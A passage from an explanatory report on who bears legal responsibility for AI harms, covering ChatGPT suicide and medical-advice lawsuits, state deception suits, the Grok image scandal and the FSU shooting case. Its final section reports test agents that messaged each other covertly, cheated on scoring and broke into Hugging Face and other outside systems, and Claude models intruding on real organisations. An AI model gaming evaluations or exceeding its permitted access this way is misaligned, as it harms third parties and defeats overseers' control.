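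The cap on liability is a weaker defence, because it should not apply to a death if the court treats ChatGPT as a product. Whether Section 230 protects OpenAI is less settled, but recent rulings on social media are discouraging for the company. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a California judge again rejected social media companies' argument that the law shields them from claims about young users' mental health, and sent three cases to trial. Those companies mostly distribute other people's posts, whereas ChatGPT wrote the replies Adam received.

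Another ruling in the social media litigation may help OpenAI. The court had earlier dismissed the product liability claims but kept the negligence claim against all the companies, according to *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024). If a judge treats ChatGPT the same way, the Raines will have to prove that OpenAI was careless and may need another argument against the cap.

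### The coordinated California cases

The Raines' lawsuit is now part of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP 5431), in which one judge manages related cases from several California counties. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy brought together 12 cases and paused them until a judge could take charge. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Coordination avoids repeated work and conflicting rulings, but it can delay the case of a family that sued before the others.

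*The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises the eight cases in the original motion for coordination, with the caveat that the motion is partisan. Five of the cases concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three were adults, so arguments about parental permission or parental controls do not apply to their cases.

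The lawyers argue in the motion that ChatGPT's design encouraged psychological dependence through its memory of intimate details, human-like manner, flattery, efforts to prolong conversations and constant availability. Users can turn off memory, but most of the other features are OpenAI's choices. The misuse defence is weaker against this theory than against a complaint about one dangerous answer, because someone who becomes dependent through long conversations is using the chatbot much as the company intended. But dependence develops gradually and has many possible causes, so the families may find it harder to prove what the design contributed.

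Four of the cases also rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. The families argue that breaking this law is itself evidence of negligence, which would focus the trial on what the company did. But intent is difficult to prove, because a chatbot's encouraging reply doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI meant to encourage a suicide, and courts have little experience of attributing intent to a company based on what its software wrote.

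In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team of four co-lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee to represent the families, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He said he would restructure the team if its members failed to work together. By then Microsoft was also a defendant. The ruling left the disputes over misuse and causation for later. On 1 December the San Francisco broadcaster KQED described families who were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

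More cases will probably join. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the families, announced a lawsuit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. They allege that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

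If the lawyers' account is right, OpenAI cannot point to earlier risk factors, as it did in Adam Raine's case. But philosophical conversations may contain fewer obvious warning signs, so OpenAI may more plausibly argue that it could not have detected the danger. Tech Justice Law also announced lawsuits for two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Both are recovering and may be able to testify about how the conversations affected them.

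### Two lawsuits over the Soelberg deaths

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT strengthened his delusions, including his belief that she was spying on him. A bank acting for Adams's estate sued in California state court, and that case became one of the 12 in JCCP 5431. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court in December 2025.

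OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because it was so similar to the state case. He refused on 13 April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while the federal case is about whether it contributed to the suicide. Seeborg doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

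OpenAI can point to Soelberg's conduct, the terms he accepted and his history of alcohol abuse in defending against his estate's claims. His agreement to those terms doesn't bind his mother, and she wasn't the one misusing ChatGPT, but in the case over her death OpenAI can still argue that her son's decision to kill her was the real cause.

### What Garcia v. Character Technologies settled

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following conversations with the company's chatbots. In May 2025 the judge let much of the case go ahead, including claims over the chatbot's design and the company's alleged failure to warn, but the case ended without a verdict.

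Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* describes the question of whether the chatbot was a product as still open after the ruling, while *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) presents the classification as settled. The first description is safer because at that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The classification also applied only to claims about the app's design.

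The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court or jury decided whether the chatbot's design contributed to Sewell's death or how much a child's own conduct should count. The ruling still gives later claimants reasoning to cite and shows that a design claim can survive an early attempt to dismiss it. But California's state courts don't have to follow it, and a settlement doesn't prove that a company was at fault.

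### What a "not medical advice" notice is worth

At least three lawsuits filed in California in 2026 concern medical or drug advice from ChatGPT:

- The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, sued in May. They say the chatbot acted as a "drug coach" and failed to warn him about lethal combinations, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026).
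- A Florida pastor sued in July. He alleges that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive blockage in the arteries of his lungs, as Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports.
- The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued in October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive.

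A notice that ChatGPT's answers are not medical advice could help OpenAI in all three cases, but probably most against the pastor, who put off seeing a doctor. If the notice clearly told him to see one about his symptoms, OpenAI could argue that the warning was adequate and that he would have avoided the harm by following it. He could reply that the chatbot's specific advice reassured him enough to ignore a general notice. The court would need to know where the notice appeared and what the chatbot wrote after he described his symptoms.

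The notice is a weaker defence in the epilepsy case, because a dosing schedule written for one patient is in practice medical advice, even if it is labelled otherwise. Her parents argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI could respond that licensing laws apply to people who treat patients, and that an automated answer is more like a medical reference book. But a reference book doesn't contain a dosing schedule written for a particular reader. The parents could also bring a design claim, arguing that ChatGPT should have refused to write the schedule without a doctor's involvement, and the notice alone would not defeat that claim.

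OpenAI has a stronger argument about the user's conduct in Nelson's case, because an adult who takes drugs recreationally usually knows that they can be dangerous. But he may not have known which combinations could kill him. If he asked about one and ChatGPT left out the danger or encouraged him, he would not have learned of the danger from a standard notice. A jury could reasonably blame both Nelson and the company.

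OpenAI will also have to show what each user saw. By 2025, medical disclaimers had almost disappeared from chatbots' answers. If ChatGPT gave these users confident answers and the only caution was in the terms of use or a general line under the chat box, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that they ignored a clear warning.

### Eight states sue over claims of safety

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they coordinated the lawsuits, share lawyers and use long identical passages in their complaints. They mainly allege that OpenAI said, without good grounds, that ChatGPT was safe. The Arizona Attorney General's Office titled its announcement *Attorney General Mayes Announces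 Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, and Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of "lying to Iowans".

The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They say OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable and seemingly compassionate to win users' trust. They also say the company gave a misleading impression of safety, citing the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, safeguards that users can easily get round, and an unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. They further accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. None of this has been established yet, as Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* points out.

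OpenAI replied that it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It listed safeguards that reduce teenagers' exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content, and reminders to take breaks. It said nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. It also repeated that users under 18 need a parent's permission.

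The safeguards are relevant if they work well, but an average is weak evidence of how well they protect the few teenagers who spend hours a day confiding in a chatbot. The permission rule makes parents partly responsible for teenagers' safety, and the states argue that OpenAI misled parents about the risk.

These claims depend less on the user's conduct because the alleged wrong is what OpenAI told the public. Suppose the company tells two families, without good evidence, that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The statement is equally misleading to both, even if only one family sets up the parental controls, and a state can challenge it before either child is harmed.

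State laws make deception claims easier for attorneys general to win. Arizona's consumer fraud law covers deception whether or not it misled or harmed anyone. Iowa's generally lets the attorney general seek a court order or refunds without proving that a consumer relied on a false statement or suffered a loss. The attorneys general are also enforcing the law themselves, so the terms a user accepted don't prevent them from suing. The Raines have to prove what contributed to their son's death, whereas a state can win a deception claim without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

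Warnings still matter, because a reasonable parent might not have been misled if OpenAI clearly mentioned a risk wherever it promoted ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI's defense would also be stronger if its statements were vague enough to count as opinion, or if its own tests supported them. A specific claim that a safeguard protects teenagers is much easier to check than a general one such as "We work hard on safety." The states' case would be stronger if internal documents showed that OpenAI knew of a danger while telling parents otherwise.

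Users' conduct may matter more for the states' other claims. The states also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). To win that claim, they may have to show what ChatGPT contributed to harm across the population, and OpenAI can then raise the same arguments about other causes that it makes against families.

Florida brought the first state lawsuit against OpenAI in June, accusing the company of hiding serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The office's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so" and a reference to OpenAI's web page on parental controls. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'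 against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida cites the death of Adam Raine, which is at the centre of a separate case, as an example of the danger to minors. California filed a lawsuit in November that also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

The remedy will determine how much a state's victory helps users. Florida has requested, among other things, an order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. On its own, such an order could leave the product unchanged, because OpenAI could comply by promising less and warning more. Users would then still have to protect themselves. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight states also want courts to make OpenAI change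 how ChatGPT operates and strengthen its protections. State lawsuits have already secured changes of this kind from Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims by nearly every state.

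## When users harm other people with AI

Most of the people in the lawsuits against chatbot companies were harmed while using a chatbot themselves. The case for blaming the user is strongest when the user sets out to hurt someone else. A man who wants a fake nude picture of a colleague can easily refrain from making one, without checking a second source, changing settings or taking a course in AI literacy. It is plainly fair to expect this of him, so the dispute is over what the company owes the colleague even if everyone agrees that the man is guilty.

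### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, which owned X, to alter photographs of real people. A user could reply to a stranger's holiday picture with a short request, and Grok would post the altered version publicly from its own account. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users got it to undress children, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes show them being physically harmed.

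Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. The group classed about 65% of the sample as sexualised, and around 100 of those images appeared to show children. From this, it estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

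The second estimate depends on only about 100 images, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The group also counted pictures of people in swimwear and did not examine the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many images showed real people who had not consented. Its method therefore doesn't justify saying "at least 23,000", and some of those images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. *The New York Times* gave a lower total, 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, which is still 200,000 a day.

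X first addressed its users, with its Safety account warning at the start of January that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Around 9 January, X began letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account. On 14 January, it announced a technical block meant to stop the account from putting real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, whether or not the user paid.

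The January warning compared asking Grok for an illegal image to uploading one. That is fair to the user, who wanted the image and asked for it. But an uploader already has a finished image, while this user supplied only an ordinary photograph and a written request. The warning didn't mention that xAI's model made the illegal part or that Grok's own account published the result.

### Punishing users or changing the product

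The warning may have deterred some people, but it did not stop many others. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, found that over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, Grok's account posted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or showed people undressed.

Punishment is also slow at this scale. An investigator who spent only an hour on each of the 23,000 images that appeared to show children would need more than 11 years, working full-time. In each hour, the investigator would have to identify the child, trace the account and find out which country's police should act. X can suspend accounts much faster, but a suspended user can often open another.

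After X let only subscribers request images from Grok's account, *The New York Times* found that the number of images from the account fell sharply. But people who didn't pay could still use Grok's separate app and website. The British prime minister's office complained that X had simply turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

After X announced the technical block, Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The test was small and measured how often Grok complied, not how many images people were making, and Grok's public account had become more restrictive than the chatbot. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests, so a safer design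 was clearly possible.

These measurements support changing the product, but they can't show how much each step achieved. The warning was still in force when the later changes came. By then newspapers were covering the scandal, regulators had contacted X, and some users may have grown bored. The limit to subscribers also worked partly as a threat, because X holds their payment details and can identify them more easily. X defended the limit on that ground.

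Records of requests would separate the effect of the threat of punishment from that of the block better than counts of images would. If the threat worked, fewer people would have asked Grok to undress someone, whereas if the block worked, people would have kept asking but received fewer pictures. X may have such records, and a regulator with the power to demand information could ask for them.

### What the regulators can reach

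Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act has required X to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing it, and remove it quickly. X therefore can't meet these duties just by showing that it punished people afterwards.

The case was still open on 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued provisional findings. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified adult age could sometimes see pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed this at once when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case without deciding whether X had broken the law. If Ofcom finds a breach in the remaining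 part of the case, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok app for making the same pictures. In a February update on the investigation, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside all three if its users can't interact with each other, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't produce pornography. If a user got Grok to post an undressed picture of a colleague on X, X's duties on illegal content would cover the picture. If he made it in the separate app and kept it on his phone, those duties would generally not apply to its creation, and the colleague would have no way to know which product he had used.

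Other rules cover part of this gap. Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks, which the Act requires for pornographic material. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI in February. The investigation covers both Grok's development and its use, and is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images.

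British law also became stricter for users. It was already illegal to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI, and from 6 February it also became illegal to create or request one. This closed a legal gap for the man with the separate app, but not for the company. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in general that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

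The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the outcome as undecided. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

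Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok in its reports because Grok is either part of X or a related system. X could answer that Grok is a separate service, but her reading makes sense for the version that replied to users on X and posted its pictures there. If the Commission agrees, X's failure began before any user typed a request, and punishing all those users would not repair it.

The EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools. The ban, which was added to the AI Act and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing the ones Europe already has. She has a point about X, but the Digital Services Act's duty to assess such risks applies only to the largest platforms and search engines, so a small undressing app would escape it, however much damage it did in one school. Enforcing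 the ban against apps that advertise undressing should be fairly simple. It will achieve much less if regulators pursue only those apps, because people also made such images with Grok, which has many other uses.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured several others. State authorities later disclosed that he had used ChatGPT. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, they said it gave him information about when and where he would find the most victims, which gun and ammunition to use, and the extra media attention an attack can attract if children are involved.

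Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two people killed in the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Others followed, including Reese Gourley, a survivor who sued in August, as Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing. It has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits, arguing that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360 also reports that OpenAI said in an earlier filing that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

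The argument about facts has some force. Students, caterers and journalists have good reasons to ask when a campus building is busy, and hunters ask about ammunition. A company held responsible for every crime its facts assisted might refuse many innocent questions. But unlike the publisher of a campus guide, a chatbot receives a user's questions together and in order. An answer about busy times means something different if the previous question was about mass shootings. The full conversations therefore matter more than whether each answer was accurate. And if ChatGPT did explain how to get more media attention for an attack, probably few people would have an innocent reason to ask for that.

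Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has also responded to a free-speech defence, arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct. Both sides could draw on a 1997 case in which a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, after a murderer followed its instructions. The court held that free speech did not automatically protect detailed help with a crime. However, the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, which OpenAI has not done.

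If the court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, the families will lose their strict liability claims but could still try to prove negligence. They would then face the argument that a third party committed the crime. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as the criminal's responsibility alone, but they make exceptions when a defendant should have foreseen the crime and had a duty to guard against it. A landlord who ignores a broken front door after a series of burglaries can be liable for the next one. OpenAI says it could not have known what this gunman planned. The families need to show that his messages gave the company reason to suspect him, and that it could have done something that would have made a difference.

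The court had apparently not ruled on the requests for dismissal by early December 2026. In Florida's own lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge ruled in September only that the case should go back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the state's attorney general asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing models (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). Such an order would go far beyond what the shooting alone could justify, since OpenAI can change how ChatGPT responds to talk of violence without stopping model development.

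### The general-purpose excuse

Companies in both positions can point out that their systems have many uses. People who sell kitchen knives aren't held responsible for stabbings, nor are telephone companies for the frauds their customers commit by phone. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2024) quotes, thinks that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable, only big companies with large legal teams could build them. He would instead regulate how people use AI in risky fields such as healthcare and criminal justice.

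*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a foundation on which nearly all other activity will come to depend, and notes that American law broadly protects providers of such technologies when people misuse them. It also predicts that any liability system for the most advanced AI would in practice make developers pay no matter how careful they had been. That would be a serious problem, because developers gain less from taking care if care doesn't change what they owe.

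In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find it puzzling that a technology's other uses should excuse its provider from responsibility for the harmful ones. They identify six factors that explain when this excuse is persuasive, and use them to analyse generative AI.

One plausible answer to their puzzle is that a provider often can't prevent the bad uses without losing the good ones. For example, a knife too dull to cut a person would also be useless for cutting meat. If so, the excuse protects the useful activity, and it is weaker where a provider can block the harmful use alone. The table compares the two cases on this and some related questions. These questions are simpler than Grimmelmann and Widder's analysis and don't reproduce their six factors.

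| Question | Grok on X | ChatGPT and the Florida shooting |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system supply? | The harmful picture itself | Information that the gunman allegedly used in planning |
| Could the provider stop the harmful use and keep the rest? | Largely, since few people have a good reason to undress a stranger's photograph | Only partly, since many of the questions have innocent uses |
| What could the provider know? | Grok's account posted the pictures in public, so X could see the pattern | The two sides disagree about what his messages revealed |
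| Did the provider spread the result? | Yes, on its own network | No, ChatGPT replied to him privately |
| Did someone else's decision come between the output and the harm? | No, once Grok had posted the picture | Yes, he decided to shoot |

The excuse is weak for Grok on every row. Rival chatbots refused such requests and still worked as general-purpose tools, so Grok did not have to comply in order to be one. The excuse is considerably stronger for ChatGPT, but still incomplete, because OpenAI runs the system while people use it and can change its responses, whereas a knife seller has no control over a knife after the sale. If the transcripts show a user plainly describing an attack, ChatGPT's other uses would be a poor reason for helping him plan it.

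Howard's proposal to regulate uses also fits the Grok case badly. In a regulated field such as medicine, an inspector can check the hospital, but using AI to undress someone in a photo on a social network doesn't happen within such a field. The people applying the technology are millions of private individuals, and only X deals with all of them.

The excuse works better for a developer that publishes a model for others to run. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) examines when German law might hold a provider criminally responsible for child abuse images that users generate. In its baseline scenario, the provider has released only a general-purpose model, not an app, and can't store users' requests, actively help them share the images or make money from them. Other scenarios vary these facts and whether nudity is part of the model's purpose. X differed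 greatly from the baseline because it ran the service, published the pictures and charged for access after 9 January. A developer that publishes a model can still do a good deal to prevent abuse before release, for example by keeping abuse material out of the training data.

Developers' liability need not be unlimited, because a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution should win under the risk-utility test that American courts generally apply to design claims. Companies may reasonably worry that juries will apply the test badly after a terrible crime, but that is a reason to define the precautions clearly. Lawmakers could, for instance, require image tools to block requests to undress real people, and could protect companies that meet a tested standard.

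### Guilt and duty at the same time

X's warning to users and Ofcom's investigation can both be justified, because they concern different conduct. The warning concerns a user's decision to humiliate someone, while the investigation concerns the company's decisions about what Grok would do when asked and who would see the result. Either the user or the company could have prevented a particular picture alone, and neither is excused by the other's failure to do so.

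Society needs both prosecution of users and blocks by companies because each covers cases the other misses. A block on Grok does nothing about a man who runs an undressing model on his own computer, so the threat of prosecution has to deter him. Prosecution does little about an anonymous user in another country, but a block at X stops him too. A block also works before anyone has seen the pictures, which is better for the people in them.

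Two people can both be fully guilty of a crime, but when a court divides compensation by fault, the shares must add up to 100%. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gives mock jurors a case of this kind in which nobody meant any harm. An author emails his unpublished novel to friends, forgetting his publisher's advice to share it through a link that prevents downloading. One friend uploads it to an AI system to get feedback. The company trains the system on uploads unless users opt out, the system later reproduces key passages, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. The author, his friend and the company could each have prevented the loss.

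When a malicious user shares the fault with a company, the victim may collect only a small part of her damages. Suppose a woman wins $100,000 over an AI-generated nude picture of her, and the jury puts 90% of the fault on an anonymous user and 10% on the company. In a state where each party pays only its own share, she collects $10,000 unless someone finds the user. The worse the user's conduct looks to the jury, the less the company pays, even if it could easily have blocked the picture.

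In 1997 Florida's highest court refused to allow this kind of reduction in a case about a man shot in a shop's car park. It held that businesses accused of poor security could not lower their share by pointing to the gunman, because he was the danger they had a duty to guard against. In 2023 the state's lawmakers changed the rule for property owners, and juries must now also consider the criminal's share. If the Florida State University cases reach a jury, the families and OpenAI will probably argue over which approach applies to a chatbot.

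## Harms that no user's choice can prevent

When someone uses AI to make a fake nude picture, a court can at least ask how much the user is at fault. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. No user had asked them to, and users could not have prevented the break-in by checking answers, changing settings or following a usage policy.

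Focusing on users misses harm in at least four situations. An AI system may do something nobody requested. It may hurt people who never used it. It may do harm that is too small for one person to notice but adds up across a billion users. Or the developer may make the decisive choice before anyone uses the product, when training, testing or releasing the model. These situations often overlap.

### Acts that no user requested

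OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. Many copies of the models worked as agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. For the test, OpenAI had also turned off some of the safeguards that its public products use, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring software would examine their methods and fail them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging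 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's version of the software never checked their methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets. Individual carelessness played a small part, because the agents used account credentials that people had left exposed online. But the agents also exploited previously unknown software flaws, and ChatGPT users could do nothing about the exposed credentials or the flaws. OpenAI called the incident evidence that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

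OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents, according to the company's blog post and accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | The managers who handled the July alarm did not grasp what the messages meant |
| 27 June | An alert that led back to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
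| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal system | Took the system offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert | Began stopping the tests and, a day later, connected them to Hugging Face |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week late. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

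OpenAI concedes that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The admission is credible because it is embarrassing, but METR did not test it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains that the agreed scope of the investigation left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. So METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did, but the account of who could have stopped them comes mostly from OpenAI.

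OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left a connection open by mistake. One model took data from a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

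The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. Some of the intrusions relied on weak passwords and similar lapses, so better security might have helped the victims. But Anthropic and Irregular could have prevented all three intrusions by checking the connection beforehand, or caught them sooner by watching the tests as they ran. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January.

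### Suing over the tests

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the state objects to responsibilization without using the term, arguing that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

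California alleges that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua). The state further accuses OpenAI of withholding information from the investigation and of deliberately leaving out safeguards when it trains and experiments with models (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

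OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's incidents support that point, though being common doesn't excuse the problem. OpenAI also has a good reason to test models without their usual safeguards, because a developer needs to know what a model can do to decide what protection the public version needs. The more serious complaint is that OpenAI ran such tests without reliable isolation and continued after the June alert.

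California is seeking court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI organisations being sued would each owe $200,000 in penalties. A court could instead count violations another way, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled. But orders that change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than the penalties.

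A lawsuit like this could lead companies to search their records less thoroughly or invite fewer outside investigators, if they expect the authorities to hold every incident they disclose against them. METR acknowledges that it considered this risk when it drafted its report. A legal duty to report such incidents would help, because companies would then also face a risk if they kept quiet.

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, prepared a broader complaint the same month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. That complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It argues that the companies don't understand their systems well enough to control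 them, and asks for court orders.

Unlike the attorney general, private parties such as the groups can use this California law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The state's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time to deal with a threat to its mission, so the groups may meet it.

Their complaint also cites a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If so, compensation can't be the main protection against such an incident.

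### People who never used the system

Public agencies used software to make decisions about people well before chatbots arrived. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours a week, and the algorithm cut that to 32. A nurse entered the answers to questions about her but had no authority to change the result.

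Litigation later revealed that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected the care hours of hundreds of people. Dobbs could not have found this error by being careful, because she never used the software and couldn't see how it worked. The nurse couldn't have corrected it either. The state and the software's developers could have compared its results with the nurses' earlier decisions before cutting anyone's care. In 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using the algorithm because the state had not followed the proper procedure for adopting it.

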